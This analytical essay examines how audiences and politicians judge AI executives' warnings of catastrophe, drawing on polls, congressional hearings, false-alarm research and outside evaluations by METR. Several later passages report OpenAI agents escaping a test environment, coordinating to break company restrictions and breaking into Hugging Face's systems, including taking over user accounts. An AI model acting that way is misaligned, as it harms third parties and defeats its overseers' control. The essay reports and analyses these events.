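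Hearing a long argument that AI will cause human extinction can change people's minds about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the danger and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 20 percent lowered it. The size of the change is weak evidence about the general public, because Soares wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group. But Soares works for a research institute that sells no AI, so the event shows that a warning can affect newcomers even when it doesn't come from an AI executive.

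### How AI companies compare with other industries in Britain

Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, but YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling companies far more unpopular. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants.

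The comparison is a reason to be cautious about applying research on cigarette makers to AI labs. The students who rated Zenet, the invented cigarette maker, may have been quicker to see its advertising as cynical than the British public would be to see a warning from Google DeepMind that way. AI companies have a better reputation than cigarette makers, so they have less distrust to overcome but also more trust to lose.

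### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

None of this evidence shows whether AI leaders gain or lose credibility by warning. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same warning and randomly vary the speaker. No such experiment has come to light, although a polling firm or a lab may have run one without publishing it.

The design of *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) suits this question, although the study was about misinformation rather than AI danger. Horne showed 2,049 people false information with warning labels from a social media platform, other users, fact checkers or an AI system. Every kind of label reduced trust in the information, and the AI labels did slightly better than the rest, mainly among people who distrusted news organisations. If warnings about AI danger work in a similar way, who gives them will make a modest difference on average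 and a larger one among people with strong views about that kind of speaker.

An experiment could use the 2023 extinction statement as its warning. Lab chiefs, university researchers and Hinton all signed it, so the same sentence could truthfully be attributed to any of them. One group would read no warning, and a second would read the sentence without a name. Each of the other three groups would read it as the view of a different person: a lab's chief executive, a professor with no ties to the industry, or a scientist who had left an AI company. The chief executive should vary at random among the labs, so that the result doesn't depend on what people think of one man.

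Three more groups would read the chief executive's warning, each with a different fact about his company: it was training a more powerful model, it had paused training to its own disadvantage, or it had asked for new regulation. Everyone would then estimate the chance of extinction, rate the speaker's honesty, say how far they would rely on him to handle the danger, and explain in their own words why he gave the warning. They would also rate how capable his company's models were and could choose to send a message to Congress. The order of the questions should vary, because people who have just rated a speaker may give a motive that justifies the rating.

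The four readings of the warnings lead to different predictions about how audiences would respond.

| How people take the warning | What the experiment should show |
|---|---|
| As a statement against interest | The chief executive raises belief more than the professor, and most of all after a costly pause |
| As advertising | People think more highly of the company's models but no more of them believe in the danger |
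| As a bid for favourable regulation | Belief and trust both fall when people learn that the company has asked for new rules |
| As sincere concern undercut by conduct | Trust falls when people learn that training continues, but belief hardly changes |

The experiment would need roughly 1,570 people in each of its eight groups, or about 12,500 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two speakers when about half of people believe the warning. Berinsky had about 340 per group in his study of the health care rumour, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Finding out whether Republicans and Democrats respond differently would take several times as many people.

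Reading one sentence once is also a weak imitation of seeing years of interviews, essays and rebuttals. The researchers could ask the same people again a week later, as Berinsky did, and show some of them a reply from a critic such as Huang in between. Even then, the results would show how people interpret the warnings, not what Altman or Amodei privately intends. Experiments like this are routine in political research. By March 2026, Blue Rose had combined experiments on more than a thousand videos to see which ones won votes for Democrats.

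## How politicians and officials have responded

No experiment has tested how legislators react to warnings from AI companies, but legislators' speeches, questions and bills give some idea.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry. Altman said government regulation was critical and suggested licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. Several senators took this as a sign of good faith. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), the Democrat Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, complained that most industries say they favour rules and then object to every specific one, but in this case he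 sensed a willingness that was "genuine and authentic".

Both men reasoned that a company asking for what companies usually resist must mean it. But IBM had asked for regulation too, and the two requests had little in common. When the Republican Lindsey Graham asked whether Congress should create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI systems, Altman agreed at once. IBM's Montgomery did not want a new agency and would accept licences only for some systems. A general request for regulation commits a company to very little, so Graham's specific questions were a better test of sincerity than the general requests that had surprised Durbin.

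John Kennedy, a Republican, looked for a selfish motive by asking Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI, and Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman's answer ruled out the most obvious motive but not others, since a founder can want his company to win without owning shares in it.

The Republican Josh Hawley worried about regulatory capture but did not accuse Altman of plotting it. He said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. His objection would apply even if Altman were completely honest. Marcus more clearly separated Altman's sincerity from the question of whether to trust the companies. He told the senators that, sitting next to Altman, he found it obvious that Altman's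 fears were sincere. He also said that the big companies' plan amounted to asking for trust, asked why anyone should give it, and warned that badly designed rules would keep out small competitors.

The senators were less interested in the danger that worried Altman most, and asked mainly about elections, copyright, privacy and children. Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 remark about the threat from superhuman AI, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, although he signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

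Altman won sympathy for his proposal from senators who had barely discussed the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Many of them already had another reason to act. Durbin, Blumenthal and the Democrat Chris Coons said Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake. The year before, Peter Welch, also a Democrat, had proposed a commission to oversee digital companies.

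### What followed the hearing

The subcommittee held another hearing on 25 July, four days after the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) reported "bipartisan unanimity" in favour of regulation. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, Blumenthal and Hawley released a framework in September for a law with enforceable safeguards. The framework combined licensing by an independent body, which Altman had asked for, with the right to sue that Hawley wanted.

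Congress never passed the regulation Altman had asked for in 2023. President Biden issued an executive order that October requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of AI models would be "disastrous". The senators who praised him in 2023 had judged his sincerity at that hearing, and his testimony did not commit OpenAI to keep asking for regulation.

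Two senators at the hearing also made an early version of the argument that Trump would use in 2026. When Hawley asked about a six-month pause in developing stronger models, Blumenthal replied that the rest of the world would not wait and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. The Democrat Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race," shortly before calling Altman's values compelling. Neither senator doubted Altman, but both opposed a pause, as he did, because they thought other countries or companies would ignore it.

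### Britain and the European Union

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street on 24 May 2023. The government's account listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. In a speech on AI that October, Sunak quoted the extinction statement and argued that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, political leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously.

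In the same speech, Sunak said governments should not rely on those developers "marking their own homework" on safety, because they were competing to build the best models fastest. He took the warnings seriously enough to set up a public institute to test models, but he declined to rush into legislation because he doubted that anyone could write good laws for something so poorly understood. He also told the public not to lose sleep over extinction, which some experts thought would never happen.

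Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her State of the Union speech in September 2023 and noted that AI developers were among its signatories. But the Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement, so the warning cannot have been the reason for the law.

Her colleague Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the Act, had been blunter about Altman. Eight days after asking the Senate for licensing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. Breton replied publicly that there was no point in attempting "blackmail". Altman soon said he had no plans to leave. A company can consistently favour one set of rules and oppose another, but Breton had now seen a company support regulation in general and object to specific rules, as Blumenthal had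 complained that other industries did.

### Trump, from "hoax" to guardrails

Trump responded to the warnings of September 2026 within two days. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a hoax. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump grouped it with climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into his links with Russia. The same day Trump telephoned Huang during a live interview at a technology conference and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

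Trump also questioned why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. People who believe the warnings often ask the same question and conclude that the executives must be telling the truth, but Trump became suspicious. His suspicion is understandable, because a listener who is almost certain that a danger is imaginary will find a hidden motive more likely than a real threat. If the listener in the earlier example, who thought executives seldom give needless warnings, had started from 1 percent instead of 30, a warning would have raised her estimate of the danger only to about 7 percent.

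Trump already had a poor opinion of Amodei. His administration had repeatedly clashed with Anthropic, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, Scribner (2026) quotes Trump accusing Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". But Altman and Musk had said much the same as Amodei, so the quarrel with Anthropic cannot fully explain Trump's reaction.

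Most of Trump's other arguments did not depend on whether the executives were credible. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. He also said that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The first argument is about the disadvantages of slowing down and the second is about the need for new laws, so someone who fully believed Amodei's botnet forecast could still make both. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture the year before, made a similar argument when he said that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI without a regulatory framework.

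Trump claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, but China's Foreign Ministry criticised the calls for a slowdown that same Monday. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. China had its own reason to dislike Anthropic's proposals, which included the block on chip sales to China. Both governments dismissed the warning while treating each other as the competitor to worry about, so their reactions are weak evidence of whether it was true.

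Over the next two months Trump moved part of the way towards the views of the people he had mocked. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

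These statements can be reconciled because Trump's position on regulation changed much less than his stated view of the danger. Between September and November, he stopped calling the danger imaginary and started calling it manageable. He opposed strict rules throughout, and cited competition with China as a reason in both months. None of these later statements suggests that he had come to trust Amodei or Altman. A task force under an intelligence chief is also a way to treat AI as a national security matter without giving the companies the law they had asked for.

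### Sanders and Casar use the warnings as evidence

In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. The findings at the start of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) consist almost entirely of quotations from technology leaders and researchers. They include Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, and Musk's comparison of AI with "summoning the demon". The bill also lists the personal fortunes of the richest of them, beginning with Musk's $826.6 billion.

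The bill also cites people who were not giving warnings. Its list of catastrophic consequences includes Jeff Bezos's reported plan to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots and the size of a data centre that Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana. Sanders treated boasts, business plans and warnings as the same kind of evidence because he was using them all against the people who made them.

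American courts allow something similar. A party to a lawsuit can quote an opponent's own words against them without showing that the opponent is honest or that the words were damaging when spoken. This test is looser than the one for statements against interest. Sanders can likewise rely on Amodei's and Altman's warnings while regarding AI's leaders as "oligarchs". But an opponent's words can be wrong. If Bender is right that talk of superintelligence is a form of hype, Sanders has based part of his case on industry marketing.

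On 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders argued that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control of a dangerous technology, "it is irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Amodei and Altman accept much the same premise but want to continue more slowly, and both have ruled out a halt.

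The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also explains why Sanders and Casar distrust the companies. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous to handle, but the announcement says that none has taken "meaningful steps" to back this up. This was before OpenAI reported pausing the training of its most capable models in September. The announcement also describes the July incident, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents gained internet access and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

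Sanders and Casar released *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 23 September. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which advanced systems would need federal approval. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Amodei and Altman had given warnings to win support for a managed slowdown, and those warnings became part of the case for outlawing what their companies are trying to build.

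Some lab employees supported the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path. Both men were asking Congress to ban part of their employers' work, which went more plainly against their own interests than anything Amodei or Altman had asked for.

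The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Sanders has used the warnings for purposes far from what the people who issued them intended, but he has not yet gotten a law passed based on them.

### Influence or coincidence

It is hard to say which officials the warnings influenced, because so much happened at once. The break-in at Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation, the chief executives' statements and the polls showing widespread fear came between July and September, and the midterm elections followed on 3 November. Fortune noted that possible presidential candidates for 2028 had rushed to publish AI proposals. Newsom signed an order on 18 September to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI four days later. Both men would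 have had good reason to act even if Amodei had never written his essay.

The September statements cannot have prompted Sanders's bill, because he had already announced it. His position became more drastic between March, when he wanted to stop data centres, and September, when he wanted to ban superintelligence. The break-in happened between those months, and he put it at the centre of his argument. He quoted the executives both times, so the break-in is a more likely reason for the change than their warnings. The warnings may still have helped him persuade others, or first made him worry about AI.

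Citing a warning is weak evidence that it influenced a politician. Politicians look for authorities who support what they already want, and a company's own chief executive is unusually useful because the company can hardly dismiss him as ignorant. Welch wanted a commission before he heard Altman, and the European Commission had proposed its law before von der Leyen read out the extinction statement. The developers' warnings are more likely to have influenced Sunak directly, since he gave them as a reason to act, but he had many other advisers, and ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject for every government that year.

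The warnings could also have influenced Trump indirectly, through his voters. His first response was hostile and he thought the warnings' author was a fraud, so it is unlikely that the executives persuaded him themselves. But by mid-September most of his voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, which gave him an electoral reason to sound more careful. The warnings may have helped to frighten those voters, but the polls do not show whether they did.

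A policy that copied a distinctive proposal from one of the leaders would be stronger evidence. The nearest example is the White House accord that Amodei likened to his plan for outside evaluators. But he has an interest in making that comparison, and the idea was not new. At the 2023 hearing, Altman asked for independent audits of AI models, and Blumenthal had already called for independent researchers to be given access, in his opening remarks before any witness spoke.

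## Whether later events strengthen or weaken the warner

Someone who cannot tell whether Amodei or Altman is right can wait to see what happens. Much of the research on how people treat someone who has raised a false alarm concerns weather forecasts, because forecasters warn often and people soon learn whether the storm came.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tests whether false alarms make later warnings less effective by comparing parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. It analyses tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004, holding other factors constant. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. The national share of false alarms fell over the period, which the paper estimates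 reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent. A warning service can therefore apparently regain some of the attention it has lost.

However, they counted casualties and did not ask anyone what they believed. Some victims may have distrusted the forecasters, while others may have believed the warning but been tired of sheltering for nothing.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the idea in a laboratory. Students decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of a series of winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. A computer aid advised most of the students, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salt. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014),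 gives detailed results for 354 students. In the table, a compliance score of 1.00 means that the advice had no influence on what students did.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | False alarms, as a share of its warnings | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
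| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the aid more when it gave fewer false alarms. But they ignored the version that warned least, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. A forecaster can lose influence by failing to warn as well as by giving false alarms. Huang, who puts the chance of an AI doomsday at zero, risks losing influence by failing to warn.

The differences in trust are small, and among students who saw only the advice, those whose aid gave 60 percent false alarms did no better than those whose aid gave 64 percent. Telling students the chance of freezing helped more. Those who saw it alongside the advice gave an average trust rating of 2.74, compared with 2.49 for the others, and they followed the advice more closely and made better decisions. By analogy, if a decade passes without a catastrophe, Amodei may lose less trust for having given a figure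 of 25 percent than he would have for predicting disaster without qualification. But the students saw dozens of forecasts and learned the outcome of each, and nobody has a record like that for AI catastrophes.

### How a warning can be right and not come true

If the chance of catastrophe really is 25 percent, there will probably be no catastrophe. Suppose a listener cannot decide between Amodei's 25 percent and a sceptic's 1 percent, and takes both figures to cover the next ten years. She thinks each man is equally likely to be right. If the ten years pass safely, the probability that Amodei had the better estimate becomes

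0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.43.

A decade of safety lowers the listener's confidence in the warner from 50 percent to 43 percent. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, one safe year lowers it only to about 49 percent. Critics therefore claim far too much when they say the warning is refuted because nothing has happened yet. But the same arithmetic means an executive who exaggerates a rare danger will hardly ever get caught, so he has little reason to be careful with his numbers.

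Precautions make it even harder to judge whether a warning was right. If the labs slow down and no disaster follows, Amodei can say that the slowdown worked, and Huang can say that there was never any danger. Settling the disagreement would require knowing what would have happened without the slowdown. Forecasts with a date and warnings about a particular model are easier to check.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019

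In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, and released only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, two computer scientists outside the company had built and published their own copy.

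Critics have treated the episode as a false alarm ever since. It belongs to Anthropic's record as much as to OpenAI's, because Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time and Jack Clark was its policy director.

OpenAI had been more tentative than its critics remember. It called the delay an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Nine months without obvious misuse was weak evidence against its warning, since for most of that time the public had only the smaller versions. Stronger language models later made machine-written spam, fake reviews and propaganda commonplace, so the company was right about the kind of harm.

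The warning was wrong about when that harm would come, which is a serious mistake because it was meant to justify holding back one particular model. A warning that comes several years early is a false alarm, and the people who acted on it will remember that when the harm does come.

### Amodei's forecast about office jobs

In May 2025, Amodei forecast that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent at some point between May 2026 and May 2030. American unemployment was 4.2 percent when he spoke. By November 2026 it had fallen to 4.0 percent, although hiring had stalled, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). About 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work for the rate to reach even 10 percent.

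Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million. The bank also estimated that construction employment connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, though those jobs do little for graduates who want to work in fields such as marketing.

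These totals could hide much of what Amodei predicted. A company can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off, and a few hundred thousand missing first jobs would barely change the national unemployment rate. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. That is a warning sign in the direction Amodei predicted, but the decline is much smaller than the half of entry-level white-collar jobs he said could disappear.

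How much the first 18 months count against Amodei depends on whether the job losses were supposed to come gradually or suddenly. A steady rise in unemployment from 4.2 to 10 percent over five years would have brought it to about 5.9 percent by November 2026, so that version of the forecast already looks wrong. If the jump was going to be sudden, and was equally likely at any time from the end of the first year to the end of the fifth, there was only a one-in-eight chance of seeing it by now. In that case, a listener who had given the forecast a 50 percent chance should lower that to about 47 percent.

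Amodei also said that AI *could* do this. If unemployment is 5 percent in 2030, he can reply that he was describing a risk rather than predicting an outcome, which makes his deadline much less useful as a test.

### Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. The company let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Fortune (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them, and reported that roughly 40 more organisations responsible for critical software would get access.

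Outsiders could check this warning much better than the one about GPT-2, because the people who have to repair a reported software flaw find out whether it exists. Google, a competitor of Anthropic, had a strong reason to say so if the flaws turned out to be trivial. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who had no access under the restriction, thought the security risks "really are credible" and considered the delay a reasonable trade-off for giving defenders a head start.

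The restriction cost Anthropic some sales, but partners still paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they gave the model and $125 per million it produced. Critics who regard such restrictions as advertising can also argue that exclusivity is good for a product's image.

Anthropic later extended access to more partners, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. By June, METR (2026) was testing a successor, Claude Mythos 5, before its deployment. On METR's hardest software tasks, it generally did better than an early version of the model that Anthropic had held back two months before. Anthropic had therefore gained time for defenders but had not kept the ability out of use. This is consistent with its statement in April that it eventually wanted people to be able to use models of this class safely and at scale. The warning therefore applied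 to a short period, and the absence of a disaster in that period could mean that the precaution worked or that it was unnecessary.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its network and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

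Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Its models had escaped an internal test environment and attacked another company without being asked to. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Altman calling it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

The Hugging Face breach has supported the AI leaders' warnings more strongly than any other event. They had said for years that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) described the attack as the kind of science fiction that AI companies had warned would become real. Engagious found that replacing the executives' names with the story of the breach made the danger more believable to people whom the executives had not persuaded. The breach is much better evidence that agents can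 escape and do damage than that they could kill everyone. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that models are particularly capable of such attacks when their usual safeguards are removed.

Unlike a weather forecaster, Altman warns about a danger that his own company helps create. The event that showed his warnings were well founded also showed that OpenAI had failed to control its own models. It gave listeners who had trusted OpenAI to handle the danger a good reason to believe his warnings but to trust his company less.

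The disclosure also looks a little less candid because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and called in the authorities. OpenAI did reveal who was behind the attack, which Hugging Face did not know. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and believed it had meant no harm, but he added that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. He had an interest in saying so, because his business depends on companies sharing their models openly.

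Combs (2026) raised two opposite suspicions in the headline *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* A company can expect both when people think it might profit from either hiding a danger or dramatising it. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Fortune the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from them.

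OpenAI published a technical report in late August. Three outsiders, two from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, published their own findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

These reports did not satisfy Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who had worried about regulatory capture at Altman's first hearing. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley opened an investigation in September and accused OpenAI of withholding important details and giving the outside investigators too little to work with. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. In his letter to Altman, Hawley quoted the warnings of Coxon and Hubinger as a reason for the inquiry, using AI researchers' fears as evidence against an AI company much as Sanders had from the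 left.

A week later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over user accounts at Hugging Face and looked for weaknesses there as early as May, nearly two months before the main attack. If OpenAI knew this in July, its first account left out something important. If it did not know, it had been watching its agents even less closely than people thought. This is a reason to doubt the company's honesty or its competence, but not to doubt that such agents are dangerous.

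### METR's checks on Anthropic

Outside evaluators can test a lab's claims without waiting for an accident. Since early 2026, METR has repeatedly examined Anthropic's claims about how much AI is speeding up AI research, Amodei's first stated reason for slowing down. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the subject. Among other problems, the company relied on a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it poor evidence of the overall risk.

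In its next public risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's private central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

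Anthropic had left the public with an impression of more safety than its private figures supported, although it had written nothing false, since 1.97 is less than 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

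METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and they attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

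Anthropic's error made its models sound less powerful, which is awkward for critics who think the company exaggerates. A lab that used danger as advertising would want its official reports to make its models sound as powerful as possible. But the error doesn't reflect well on the company either, because a lab that has promised to take precautions when its research speeds up past a certain point has a reason to report a speed just below that point.

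METR could not show the public why it reached its conclusions because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The terms of METR's work had varied over the autumn.

| METR's work in 2026 | What Anthropic was entitled to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions, and only minor changes in response to its comments |
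| Assessment of acceleration, November | Redact anything that was not public | Redacted most of the key evidence |

The September terms come from METR (2026), which did the work unpaid. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was looking over the October review. In November METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on something Anthropic had removed, which was an important protection.

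Anthropic said it made the redactions because the evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since a company that fears a race should not publish evidence that would speed it up. But a company that only wanted to keep its methods from competitors could give the same reason. Readers have to take METR's word for much of the case, and METR said readers were relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

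### Belief in the warning, or trust in the warner

METR's assessment appears to have made people more worried. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that it had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He was surprised that the assessment surprised them, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing for months, and he asked why people had not already assumed that the labs' secret information supported their claims.

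The answer to his question is that many of these people had not believed the executives but did believe METR. Amodei had made the claim in his September essay, and it became believable when it came from an organisation with no model to sell. METR's finding was also more persuasive because, according to Mowshowitz, its staff had expected less acceleration.

It is harder to see why the assessment should have made anyone trust Anthropic more. The company deserves some credit for honesty because it let evaluators see sensitive data and publish an unflattering conclusion, but it loses some of that credit for the August report. As for whether Anthropic can handle the danger, METR had confirmed that the company was speeding up while calling for a slower pace. Scripps News put the contrast in its headline, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

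Pollsters do not seem to have asked whether METR's findings changed what people think of Amodei. Most Americans have probably never heard of METR, and those who look it up may wonder how independent it is. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and the tokens to run them. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that an evaluator that needs the labs' cooperation will avoid offending them, though the November findings are evidence against that.

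Some well-informed readers responded by calling for more outside power over the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed, although he also praised the company for allowing the investigation. Both took the danger seriously enough to want legislators to be able to read the redacted evidence without Anthropic's permission.

A reader who trusts Anthropic less because of METR's review has at least as much reason to distrust a lab that has never agreed to such a review. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private estimates only because Anthropic had shown it both. A lab that allows no outside review can understate its progress by much more without anyone noticing.
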